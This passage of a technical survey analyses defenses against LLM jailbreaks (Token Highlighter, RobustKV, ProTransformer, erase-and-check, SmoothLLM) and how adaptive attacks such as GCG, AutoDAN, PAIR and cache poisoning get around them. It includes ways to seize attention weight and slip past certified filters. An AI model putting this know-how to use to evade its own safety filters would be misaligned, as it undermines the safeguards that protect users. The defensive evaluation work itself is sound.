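The same researchers ran a stronger test on 50 examples, in which the attack altered the image to weaken the signal the defense relies on. The success rate against the defended model rose from 12% to 18%, or from six examples to nine. Against the undefended model, the same change raised it from 32% to 68%. The defense held up fairly well, but the second result doesn't fit the dilemma. If hiding from the defense made an attack less able to get past the model's own safeguards, the success rate against the undefended model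 should have fallen.

### Tests by outsiders

Nobody outside the original team seems to have published an adaptive attack on Token Highlighter. *Attention Slipping* re-tested it on newer models, but that paper is by the same three researchers and reused existing prompts. The adaptive-attack results for attention sharpening and Dynamic Token Reweighting also come from their developers.

Outside researchers have tested RobustKV more, but apparently not with a prompt attack designed to defeat it. In *MetaDefense*, the attacker retrained the model. *HijackKV* (2026) tested RobustKV and another cache-pruning defense on systems that save time by reusing one prompt's cached keys and values in another, which lets an attacker plant malicious entries. Even when the defenses removed half of the cache, the attack's success rate fell by only 19%. RobustKV deletes only entries with low attention scores,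 so it failed to remove the malicious entries, whose scores stayed high.

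## ProTransformer: attention rebuilt as a robust average

Token Highlighter and RobustKV identify particular tokens to weaken. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead changes how every attention layer combines its tokens, replacing the weighted average with a robust estimator so that a token whose value vector lies far from the rest has less effect on the result. The new layer can be added to a trained model without retraining it.

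### Attention as a least-squares estimate

Attention's output, the weighted average z = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ of the value vectors, is also the z that minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances

a₁‖v₁ − z‖² + … + aₙ‖vₙ − z‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

2a₁(z − v₁) + … + 2aₙ(z − vₙ) = 0

and since the weights add up to one, z must be the weighted average.

Attention is therefore an M-estimator with a squared penalty and, like the mean, is sensitive to extreme values. Hou and colleagues found signs that attacks exploit this sensitivity in BERT, a small 2018 language model they used to classify text. When an attack altered words in a movie review, the value vectors of the altered tokens moved farther from the layer's original output.

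### Other penalties and the reweighting method

The robust layer replaces the squared distance with a penalty ρ(d) on the distance d between a value vector and the output. In the table, w(d) is the factor by which the layer multiplies a token's attention weight, leaving out constants that cancel.

| Penalty | ρ(d) | w(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | d²/2 | 1 |
| Absolute | d | 1/d |
| Huber | d²/2 up to δ, then δ(d − δ/2) | 1 up to δ, then δ/d |
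| Minimax concave | d − d²/(2γ) up to γ, then γ/2 | 1/d − 1/γ up to γ, then 0 |

The absolute penalty gives the weighted geometric median, which extends the median to vectors. The Huber penalty approximates this median when δ is small and the plain average when δ is large. The minimax concave penalty levels off at distance γ, so, like Tukey's biweight, it ignores anything farther away.

No simple formula gives the minimizer for the robust penalties, so the layer approximates it. It starts from the plain attention output, measures the distance of every value vector from that output, and computes a new average:

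new z = (a₁w₁v₁ + … + aₙwₙvₙ) / (a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)

It then measures the distances again and repeats, three times by default. On BERT, three rounds raised the average running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

Hou and colleagues prove that no round can increase the summed penalty, which we can call L(z). As a function of the squared distance, each penalty in the table is a line or a curve that bends downward, so its tangent at the current distance never lies below it. Replacing every penalty with its tangent gives an upper bound U on L that is again a weighted sum of squared distances, and U equals L at the current z. The new average minimizes U exactly, so

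L(new z) ≤ U(new z) ≤ U(z) = L(z)

The published lemma requires only that the penalty be "non-convex" in the squared distance, but the proof works only if the penalty is concave, as all the penalties in the table are.

### What the descent theorem leaves open

This theorem covers plain attention too, which uses the squared penalty, so it can't establish robustness by itself. It also doesn't guarantee that the layer finds the lowest possible penalty, and it doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the output of one layer, let alone the model's decision to refuse.

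Even where the exact minimizer is robust, three rounds may not get close to it. Suppose the clean tokens all have the value 0 and the attacker's tokens all have a value at distance p, with a share a of the attention weight. Under the absolute penalty, each round multiplies the ratio of the output's two distances, from the clean value and from the attacker's, by a/(1 − a). The plain average already has the ratio a/(1 − a), so after three rounds the output has moved this fraction of the way to the attacker's value:

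a⁴ / (a⁴ + (1 − a)⁴)

| Attacker's share of the weight | Plain attention | Three rounds | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.6% | 100% |

The fraction doesn't depend on p, so doubling the distance of the attacker's value still doubles the effect. Strictly speaking, a layer that stops after three rounds has the same breakdown point as the mean. This also holds for the Huber penalty, because it behaves like the absolute penalty at large distances. In a real model, normalization limits the length of value vectors, so the size of the fraction matters more than the breakdown point. At a 20% share, the improvement over plain attention is large.

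With one token on each side, the formula gives the same output after three rounds of reweighting as attention sharpening does at a temperature of 0.25, because both raise each weight to the fourth power. This is odd because Hu and colleagues proposed sharpening to make the largest weights larger, while ProTransformer is meant to keep any one token from dominating. The two methods differ when many tokens share similar values, because reweighting favors the group with the largest total weight and sharpening favors the single token with the largest weight.

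### Breakdown depends on attention weight

In the table, the attacker's influence shrinks if its share of the weight is below one half and grows if its share is above one half, regardless of the number of tokens. For the exact geometric median, suppose one token has a weight a greater than 1/2. Moving the estimate a distance t away from that token's value adds a·t to the summed penalty. By the triangle inequality, the move can lower the other tokens' part by at most (1 − a)·t, which is less. The minimum is therefore at that token's value, wherever the others are. With the Huber penalty, the estimate is within δ of that value.

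Other work on weighted medians reaches the same conclusion. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) gives an example with three objects in which one outweighs the other two combined, so changing that object alone breaks the median. *Wasserstein medians* (2023) proves that medians of probability distributions break down once the corrupt inputs hold at least half the weight.

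An attacker can get half of the weight with very few tokens because the softmax is exponential. In a prompt of 20 tokens, let 19 have equal scores and let the score of the last exceed theirs by s. Its weight is

exp(s) / (exp(s) + 19)

which passes one half when s passes ln 19, or about 2.94. At that point the geometric median lands on this one token. If all the scores were equal, the attacker would need ten tokens.

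More generally, r tokens with equal scores outweigh the other n − r once their lead exceeds ln((n − r)/r). For a 20-token suffix after an 80-token request, the threshold is ln 4, or about 1.39. The robust layer doesn't prevent such a lead, because it takes the attention weights as given and compares tokens only by their values. Lovisotto and colleagues had already found that an image patch can give one token a key that nearly all queries match. Once the attacker has a majority of the weight, the robust layer makes the attack stronger, as the 60% row shows.

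The dependence on weight can also help the defender. If one clean token has more than half the weight, the other 19 could all be corrupt without moving the median.

Below one half, the attacker's effect on the exact median has a limit, but it may be a loose one. If all the clean values lie within a distance R of some center and the attacker has a share λ of the weight, the triangle inequality keeps the estimate within

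2R(1 − λ) / (1 − 2λ)

of the center. That is 2.25R for a share of 10%, 6R for 40% and 51R for 49%. *Weight for Robustness* (2025), which studies how to combine results from many machines during training, gives an error factor for the weighted geometric median that is the square of (1 − λ)/(1 − 2λ).

### The concave penalty and its starting point

The minimax concave penalty can have several local minima, and the one the layer finds depends on where it starts. The layer starts from the plain average, so an attacker can steer it to a bad minimum by moving that average.

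Suppose the clean tokens have value 0 and 60% of the attention weight, and the attacker puts 10% of the weight at 5 and 30% at 14. The plain average is 4.7. With the default γ = 4, the clean tokens and the tokens at 14 are too far from this average to count. Only the token at 5 keeps any weight, so the output moves to 5 even though that token has only 10% of the attention.

This is consistent with the descent theorem, since the summed penalty falls from 1.83 to 1.80. The penalty would be 0.80 at the clean value, but the layer never reaches that value. The geometric median of the same values is 0, so the penalty that ignores distant outliers does worse here than the geometric median's penalty, which still counts them.

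Every value can also lie farther than γ from the starting average, for example when two equally heavy groups are ten units apart. All the factors are then zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. The published code avoids an error by returning a vector of zeros for that round.

Attacks on real models may not reach such distances. In the BERT test, the altered tokens' squared distances were between 6.2 and 8.1 in every layer, or distances of about 2.5 to 2.8. At γ = 4, the penalty would usually reduce the weight of such tokens without removing them.

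### Choosing a penalty for a large model

The concave penalty worked best on BERT, which Hou and colleagues tested on news classification against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. Accuracy under attack was 19.7% with plain attention, 24.2% with the Huber penalty and 39.2% with the concave one. Without an attack, the concave penalty lowered accuracy by one percentage point. In an image transformer under a gradient attack of moderate strength, accuracy was 1.8% with plain attention and at most 1.9% with any Huber setting tested. The concave penalty reached 48.1%, at a setting that reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 98.7% to 90.8%.

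On LLaMA, however, the absolute and concave penalties hurt ordinary accuracy too much. Hou and colleagues attribute this to how the penalties treat small distances. The Huber penalty leaves the average unchanged when all the values are close together, while the other two alter it even on ordinary inputs. They recommend the Huber penalty, or a combination of Huber and concave, for large models. For the jailbreak tests on Vicuna they used Huber, which had helped much less than the concave penalty in those BERT and image tests.

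Attention sinks may be another reason for the loss of accuracy. These are tokens, often the first in the text, that attract a large share of the attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites evidence from BERT that sink tokens have value outputs near zero, so a head can contribute almost nothing by attending to them. Suppose a sink has 80% of the weight and a content word has 20%. A plain average would pass on 20% of the word's value, but three rounds with the absolute penalty would pass on only 0.4%, because the robust layer would treat the useful word as an outlier.

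### Jailbreak tests on Vicuna

Hou and colleagues tested the modified Vicuna-7B against GCG. In the transfer test, they replayed suffixes built against a model without the defense. In the adaptive test, they ran GCG directly on the modified model with budgets of 12 to 20 attack queries. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Vicuna version | Transfer | Adaptive, 12 queries | Adaptive, 20 queries |
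|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.8 | 61.4 | 87.4 |
| δ = 0.1 | 1.8 | no result | no result |
| δ = 0.3 | 21.8 | 60.2 | 78.6 |
| δ = 0.5 | 36.4 | 60.8 | 82.4 |
| δ = 0.7 | no result | 50.7 | 82.4 |

Most of the protection disappeared when the attack targeted the modified model, although the transfer results look excellent, especially at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.3, the attack success rate was 21.8% for replayed suffixes and 78.6% for suffixes optimized against the modified model. The transfer test may mostly measure the fragility of optimized suffixes, which often fail after any change to the model or the prompt, as they did when Hu and colleagues shrank random tokens in LLaMA-2.

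ProTransformer still helps somewhat under adaptive attack. GCG needed 20 queries against the version with δ = 0.3 to succeed about as often as it did with 16 against the undefended model. Success rates were still rising slowly at the end of the test, so a longer attack might narrow the gap further.

The paper reports an average improvement of 10.4 points under adaptive attack, but that figure uses the best δ for each budget. An operator has to choose one δ in advance, and the average improvement is then 9.7 points for δ = 0.7, 6.6 for 0.5 and 6.0 for 0.3.

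These results give no basis for predicting how δ = 0.1, which did best under transfer, would do under adaptive attack. A smaller δ always gave more protection under transfer, but under adaptive attack the best setting was δ = 0.7 at 12 queries and δ = 0.3 at 20. The percentages suggest that δ = 0.3 and 0.5 were tested on a little over 100 prompts, so the 3.8-point difference between them at 20 queries could easily be chance.

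Hou and colleagues used a crude measure of success, counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an". A thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), used a language model as the judge and found somewhat lower success rates for GCG than earlier work had reported, partly because its judge was stricter. A phrase list can also make a defense look good if the model apologizes in response to every prompt. Hou and colleagues don't report false refusals or the quality of ordinary answers for the modified Vicuna, and δ = 0.1 changes the attention layers more than any other setting they tested.

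### Why SmoothLLM was missing from the adaptive test

Hou and colleagues also compared ProTransformer with SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt. Against transferred attacks, SmoothLLM's strongest character-swapping setting reduced attack success on plain Vicuna to 0.9%, slightly below ProTransformer's best result of 1.8%. Combining the two usually helped, but with a weaker swapping setting, adding ProTransformer at δ = 3 raised attack success from 20.9% to 31.8%.

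ProTransformer leaves SmoothLLM out of its adaptive test, arguing that GCG can't attack it because its operations are non-differentiable. This is a poor reason, because GCG uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the candidates through the model to see which works best. An attacker could make the shortlist with plain Vicuna's gradients and run the candidates through the complete defense, much as Hu and colleagues did with Token Highlighter. The attacker could handle SmoothLLM's random alterations by averaging over many draws, as Athalye and colleagues did.

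An attacker can also work without gradients. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defense that learns which attention heads to rescale, and tests this defense with an adaptive version of PAIR that rewrites its prompts using only the defended model's replies. The same method could test SmoothLLM. Averaged over the paper's adaptive tests, AttentionSwitch rejected 85.2% of attacks, compared with 79.5% and 65.7% for two other defenses.

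Without such a test, the comparison doesn't show which defense is stronger. ProTransformer would also benefit from a gradient-free test, because three rounds of reweighting in every layer might make gradients less useful to GCG. Some of its remaining improvement could then come from obfuscated gradients.

### Why softmax attention concentrates on few tokens

Robust averaging works best when many tokens share the attention weight. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, argue that training pushes softmax attention to concentrate its weight on a few tokens.

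They study a simplified attention head with trainable scores and value vectors. During training, a token whose value is more useful than the current weighted average gets a higher score. The higher score gives the token more weight, so its value vector receives a larger share of the next update and becomes more useful still. For a two-class task with the logistic loss, they prove that this feedback eventually puts all the weight on one token, even though an even spread could solve the task equally well. The process is slow, since their bound on the other tokens' relative weights shrinks only with the logarithm of training time. With a squared loss, the process stops before one token has all the weight. The weight did not concentrate in the same way when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately.

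To test the consequences, Varre and colleagues trained small transformers to sort sequences into four classes. Each class had its own separate vocabulary, so any single token identified the class. They took two sequences from different classes, swapped the token that got the most attention in each, and checked whether the prediction changed to match the new token. In models with one layer and one softmax head, the swap easily changed the prediction, even though every other token still came from the original class.

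A geometric median wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. The corrupt token is a small minority by count, but if it has more than half of the attention, it completely determines the median. Adding heads and layers gradually removed the effect, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

Varre and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, trained alike except that one used softmax attention and the other sigmoid attention. On ordinary text, the softmax model's heads put a much larger share of their weight on a single token. The researchers didn't attack either model, so the comparison doesn't show that one token could flip a refusal. The favored token is also often the first one, and in a chat system the developer's text usually comes before the user's. An attacker's token would then have to outscore a first token that the attacker doesn't control.

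*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to counter overly concentrated attention. One penalizes it during training, and the other clips the attention weights. Clipping is easier to reason about. If no token can have more than 5% of the total weight, an attacker needs at least ten tokens to get half. A training penalty only discourages concentration on the training texts, and an attacker can search for a prompt that causes it anyway. Either method could also interfere with heads that need to copy a single token or that use an attention sink to contribute nothing.

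### Training attention with bounded penalties

Some designs build a robust estimator into attention before training. Racioppo (2025), in *Robust Filter Attention*, treats each token as a noisy measurement of a hidden state that changes along the text. The layer predicts what each earlier token implies about the current state, then gives less weight to tokens whose predictions disagree with it. If d is the disagreement, scaled by the expected noise, the weight is proportional to

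(1 + d²/ν)^(−κ)

where ν and κ control how quickly it falls. This corresponds to an M-estimator with a bounded penalty, so a token that disagrees strongly has almost no influence. Models trained this way predicted text as well as or better than ones with a standard method of encoding position, and they remained stable on texts longer than those in training. Racioppo doesn't report tests against attacks, but the results suggest that a language model can learn with a bounded penalty if it has one from the start.

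ProTransformer starts from the plain average of all tokens, but here each layer starts from the current token's own state and does one round of reweighting. A distant outlier therefore can't shift the starting point within that layer, although it may have affected the token's state in earlier layers.

Racioppo (2026), in *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator*, even derives ordinary softmax attention as a limiting case of such an estimator. This is compatible with Hou and colleagues' view of ordinary attention as a fragile average, because the two papers define outliers differently. Racioppo's outliers are tokens whose keys disagree with the query, and softmax already gives those little weight. Hou and colleagues count a token as an outlier when its value lies far from the output.

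An attacker can exploit the gap between these definitions. In Racioppo's basic model, the layer tests and averages the same vector, so a token that passes the test can't shift the average far. A standard transformer computes keys and values with separate matrices, so a token can have a key that matches the query and a value that points in a very different direction. The layer will still give that value nearly full weight. The 2026 derivation includes no training results, so it provides no evidence of how often trained models have this gap.

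Training could help ProTransformer more directly. Later layers were trained on the outputs of plain attention, and fine-tuning would let them adjust to a robust average, which might make the concave penalty usable in large models. Training on attacked examples could add to the benefit, as it did for BERT. BERT's accuracy against TextFooler was 42.1% with such training alone and 56.8% when Hou and colleagues combined it with the concave penalty. But training could also cancel some of the benefit if the model learns to put more than half of its attention on one token.

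A different change to attention has produced much larger gains under adaptive attack. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) adds information about where each piece of text came from and fine-tunes the model to use it. It aims to stop prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions that the model should ignore. GCG, run for 2,000 steps with full access to the defended model's weights, succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 50.7% without the defense. In a jailbreak, however, the request and the attack usually both come from the user, so their origin doesn't distinguish them.

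## Erase-and-check: deleting each candidate region and testing what remains

Erase-and-check is the first prompt defense discussed here that has a certificate. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The method takes each region of the prompt that an attacker might have added, up to d tokens long, deletes it, and runs a safety filter on the shortened prompt. It also runs the filter on the full prompt. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the whole prompt as harmful.

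Token Highlighter and RobustKV have to select which tokens to weaken, and a wrong selection can help the attacker. Erase-and-check avoids this selection by trying every candidate, but it has to run the filter many more times.

### Three kinds of region

The candidates depend on where the attacker is assumed to add text:

- **Suffix mode** is for text added at the end. The method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last d.
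- **Insertion mode** is for one block of text added anywhere. The method deletes every contiguous block of up to d tokens. An extended version handles k blocks by deleting every combination of k of them.
- **Infusion mode** is for single tokens scattered through the prompt. The method deletes every possible set of up to d tokens.

Infusion mode covers every attack that adds up to d tokens, anywhere in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that required this mode.

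### The guarantee

Let h(x) be 1 if the filter flags the text x and 0 if it doesn't. Erase-and-check computes

EC(x) = the largest value of h(x without R), over all candidate regions R

where one of the candidates is the empty region, which leaves the full prompt.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P and adds a region A of at most d tokens, in a place that the mode covers. The result is x. Since A is one of the candidates, the method deletes it at some point, and what remains is exactly P. Therefore

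EC(x) ≥ h(x without A) = h(P)

If the filter flags P on its own, erase-and-check flags x, even if the defender doesn't know which region is A. This holds for any added tokens, however the attacker found them.

The proof works because deletion undoes insertion. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the general principle that the set of texts reachable by insertions and the set reachable by deletions are inverses of each other. The method also has to try every length up to d. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a defense that always deletes the last two tokens, which may withstand every two-token suffix and still fail against a one-token suffix.

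If the filter's answers vary at random, the same argument applies to the probability that it flags a prompt. Averaging the result over a set of harmful requests gives the published theorem that erase-and-check detects at least as large a share of the requests after an attack as the filter alone detects before it.

Measuring the certified accuracy therefore requires only running the filter on harmful requests with no attack added. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier, detected all 120 requests held back for testing. These figures hold for all three modes and any d.

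With 120 test requests and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The test requests also came from the same collection as the training examples, so the result is weak evidence about harmful requests written in a different style.

The theorem covers one submission at a time, so if the filter's answers vary at random, an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same prompt may eventually get through.

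The proof also has a small gap because it treats the prompt as a list of tokens, while users send text. The tokenizer may merge the end of the request and the start of the suffix into one token. If it does, deleting whole tokens can't restore the exact request. Deleting characters instead would close this gap but require more checks.

### How much corruption d allows

The limit d is the maximum number of tokens the attacker is assumed to add. AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens, so with d = 20 the guarantee covers prompts in which 20 of 36 tokens, or 56%, are corrupt. The median and the Huber estimator break down when about half the data is corrupt. Erase-and-check can exceed that limit because it labels a prompt harmful if even one version is flagged, however many others look harmless.

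Kumar and colleagues show what a majority vote over the same versions would lose. With d = 20, suffix mode produces 21 versions. If the suffix has l tokens, l of the versions still contain some of it, and in the worst case the filter passes all of them. A majority requires 11 flags, so the vote can't certify a suffix longer than 10 tokens, or half of d. Even at 10 tokens, the filter would have to flag all 11 remaining versions, including one in which a 16-token request has lost its last 10 tokens. Erase-and-check only needs the filter to flag the intact request. (Maximum pooling gives an equivalent guarantee for probes.)

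### Protection against only one kind of error

The proof guarantees that an attacker who stays within the limit can't hide a request that the filter recognizes, but it doesn't rule out false alarms. Erase-and-check blocks a harmless prompt if the filter flags even one remainder. For example, it might block a question about how to kill a neighbor's weeds because, without the last word, the question seems to be about killing a neighbor.

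Kumar and colleagues offer no certificate against attacks that make a harmless prompt look harmful, arguing that no user would want this. That is reasonable for a chat in which the user writes everything, but less convincing for a system that reads web pages or emails, where someone else could plant a phrase to get the user's prompt refused. A planted phrase can trigger an ordinary filter too, but it has many more chances under erase-and-check, which runs the filter on many versions of the prompt.

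If a prompt passes, the filter has found nothing harmful in any version, so the prompt can't be a recognizable harmful request with up to d tokens added in a covered place. This guarantee applies to the prompt as received, whereas PatchCleanser's certificates apply only to clean images. If the filter flags a prompt, the operator learns only that it labeled at least one version harmful.

### The number of checks

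The number of filter runs depends heavily on the mode. The table gives the number for a prompt of n = 30 tokens, including any that the attacker added.

| Mode | Formula | d = 3 | d = 6 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 1 + d | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Insertion, one block | 1 + dn − d(d − 1)/2 | 88 | 166 | 411 |
| Infusion | 1 + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 4,526 | 768,212 | about 1.05 billion |

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. For infusion with d = 3, the sum is 1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060.

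In suffix mode, the computation erase-and-check needs grows only in proportion to d. In infusion mode it grows exponentially, which is how *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), a paper proposing a competing defense without a certificate, describes the method as a whole. With DistilBERT on one GPU, infusion mode took an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt at d = 2, 4.59 seconds at d = 4 and 28.11 seconds at d = 6, for prompts averaging only 14 tokens. Insertion mode took 0.30 seconds even at d = 30. Llama 2 was much slower, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to d = 12 for insertion and d = 3 for infusion.

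Insertion mode also needs many checks when the prompt is long. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and d = 60, it needs 118,231, while suffix mode needs 61.

### False alarms, calculated and measured

More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each check had a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, 21 checks would produce a false alarm on

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

of harmless prompts. With 4,526 checks, a false alarm would be practically certain. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 450,000 runs.

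One percent is a realistic false-positive rate for a single check. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a widely used filter, wrongly flagged 1.37% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions and 2.20% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts meant to provoke refusals. In *SelfGrader* (2026), Llama Guard's rate averaged about 1.4% over several sets and was 5.4% on OR-Bench.

But the errors are far from independent, because the versions share most of their text. In suffix mode with d up to 30, Kumar and colleagues measured false-alarm rates below 3% with Llama 2 and below 2% with DistilBERT. They had prepared both filters for fragments by instructing Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a text was unclear or incomplete, and by including shortened versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data. The test was also easy because the safe prompts, written by ChatGPT, were mostly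 short general-knowledge questions, such as one about the life of Marie Curie. A 15-token question has only 15 shortened versions, so raising d above 15 can hardly add false alarms.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which presents a voting defense, tested suffix mode with 20 checks on more varied instructions. Each defended model served as its own filter. For Vicuna-13B, the false-alarm rates on the two sets of instructions were 17.5% and 20.4%. For the other two models, the paper also gives rates for a defense that asks the model about the prompt only once. The figures below are percentages.

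| Filter | InstructionFollow, one check | InstructionFollow, 20 checks | AlpacaEval, one check | AlpacaEval, 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

If errors were independent, 20 checks with a 2.2% false alarm rate each would have flagged 36% of safe prompts, but the measured rate was 3.1%. The extra checks added few false alarms because most came from the filter's judgment of the full prompt. At least in suffix mode, the choice of filter affects the false alarm rate much more than the number of checks does. Insertion and infusion modes check many more versions of the prompt, and Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster in insertion mode.

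A poor filter makes the defended model less useful to ordinary users. With one such filter, Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 86.9% to 62.8%. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, used Llama Guard as the filter instead and found no substantial increase in refusals on 100 harmless requests.

### Attacks outside the proof

The proof requires that the original request appear intact somewhere in the prompt. If the attacker rewords the request, no deletion can restore it. Kumar and colleagues leave certificates for this case to future work. Fluent jailbreaks often reword the request. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that such prompts succeeded 13.16% of the time at every deletion depth they tried.

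The proof also doesn't cover additions that are longer than the erasure limit or in a place the chosen mode doesn't check. Suffix mode offers no guarantee against a role-play introduction before the request, even a short one. A limit of 20 tokens doesn't cover the 60-token suffixes that Hu and colleagues used to measure attention slipping.

Adaptive attacks have exploited these limits. In the semantic smoothing paper, AutoDAN prompts built against the undefended Vicuna succeeded 2% of the time when reused against erase-and-check. When AutoDAN targeted the defended model, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 90% without a defense. PAIR's success rate rose from 10% with reused prompts to 28% when it targeted the defended model. Both attacks can reword the request or surround it with more than 20 tokens, so these results don't contradict the theorem.

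A third gap is the filter itself. If it fails to flag a harmful request on its own, the guarantee doesn't cover that request, however large d is. JailbreakBench replayed four kinds of attack on four models with d = 20, and success rates ranged from 0% to 25%. It calls erase-and-check the most solid of the three defenses it compared, but notes that the attacks were not adapted to the defense. GCG still succeeded on 17% of requests to Vicuna. GCG suffixes are usually 20 tokens long. If these were too, the checks included each request without its suffix, and the filter, Llama Guard, must have failed to flag the successful ones even in that form. Llama Guard also missed 61% of successful jailbreaks when JailbreakBench tested it as a judge.

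The guarantee can also be too strong. Chen and colleagues point out that a dangerous request followed by an instruction not to answer it is arguably harmless. Erase-and-check must flag it anyway, because deleting the instruction leaves a request that the filter recognizes as dangerous. Chen and colleagues conclude that a certificate against suffixes should not cover very long ones, since a few added words can change what a prompt asks for.

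### Faster versions without a certificate

Kumar and colleagues also propose three heuristics that skip most of the checks but lack the guarantee. They tested these heuristics against GCG suffixes optimized to make DistilBERT label harmful prompts as safe. Without deletions, 20-token suffixes got past the filter every time.

RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened versions. With a 30% sample, it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. For a 20-token suffix and d = 20, only one of the 20 shortened versions is the clean request, and a 30% sample includes it 30% of the time, so the filter must have flagged many requests with part of the suffix still attached. GCG had optimized only the complete suffix. A suffix optimized to work at every length might lower detection toward 30%.

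GreedyEC tries deleting each token in turn, keeps the deletion that most increases the filter's harmfulness score, and repeats. After nine rounds, it detected over 94% of the attacked prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones. It works without knowledge of where the attack is, and the computation it requires grows only with the number of tokens times the number of rounds. But each round tests only single-token deletions, so a suffix in which no single token matters much could defeat it.

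GradEC gives every token a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the token's embedding by it, and uses gradients to find weights that make the prompt look harmful. This resembles Token Highlighter, except that GradEC rounds the weights to 0 or 1 before the filter classifies the prompt, so no token is left partly shrunken. It detected 76% of the attacked prompts after 100 steps.

All three results come from attacks on the filter alone, not from adaptive attacks on the deletion procedure.

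### Later certificates

Newer methods try to certify detection even when an attacker changes the request itself. Chen and colleagues replace tokens at random and measure how often a detector still flags the result. On AdvBench, a detector based on GPT-4o tolerated an average of 2.02 substituted tokens anywhere in the prompt. In a setting with padding after the request, a detector based on Llama-3-8B tolerated 6.41 substitutions. These certificates don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, so they complement erase-and-check but can't replace it.

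The certificates also depend on a rule that is nearly as one-sided, flagging a prompt if as few as one in 22,000 altered copies looks harmful. When Chen and colleagues raised that threshold to 10%, the average number of certified substitutions fell to zero. The certificates also take a lot of computation, with a million altered copies per prompt.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) derives another certificate for edited tokens by voting over random subsets of the prompt. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* aims to reduce the computation such methods require and includes a less compute-intensive certificate for a fixed number of insertions.

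## SmoothLLM and random deletion: voting over altered copies

Erase-and-check tries erasing every region that an attacker might have added. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, randomly alters several copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the model's answers. Random alteration can also support a proof of robustness, but only if it alters far more of the prompt than SmoothLLM usually does.

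### How SmoothLLM votes

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and alters q% of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing characters for random ones, or overwrite one contiguous patch. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM then returns a random answer from the majority group. For example, if the model refuses seven of ten copies, the user receives one of those refusals.

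Robey and colleagues based SmoothLLM on the observation that altering 10% of a GCG suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and about half on Llama-2. (The main text reports this for insertions and patches, and a figure caption reports it for swaps.) SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt because the suffix's location is unknown. With swaps and more than six copies, it kept the success rate below 1% on both models. Even two copies reduced the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama-2, since the attack then has to work on both copies to win the vote.

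All of these suffixes came from attacks on undefended models. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack. They could not compute gradients through random character changes, so they optimized suffixes against a differentiable substitute and tested them on SmoothLLM. The new suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. But this is a transfer attack, and it may have failed only because the substitute matched the real defense poorly.

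With N copies, SmoothLLM needs N times as many model queries, and the alterations make the model less accurate on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters altered, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama-2. With few copies, altering 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher attack success rate than altering less. This happened because the model's replies objected to "unrelated words and symbols", and the judge misclassified those replies as jailbreaks.

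Robey and colleagues describe a variant that preserves performance on ordinary prompts. It detects a jailbreak only if every altered copy jailbreaks the model, and otherwise returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt. They report that it resists attacks about as well as the original method. But as described, it would return the jailbroken answer whenever the attack works on the unaltered prompt and fails on at least one copy, so the description probably leaves out a step.

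### The k-unstable assumption

The paper's guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. The chance α that one copy defeats the attack is then the chance that the random alterations change at least k characters of the suffix. The defense succeeds if at least half of the N copies defeat the attack, which has the probability

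C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

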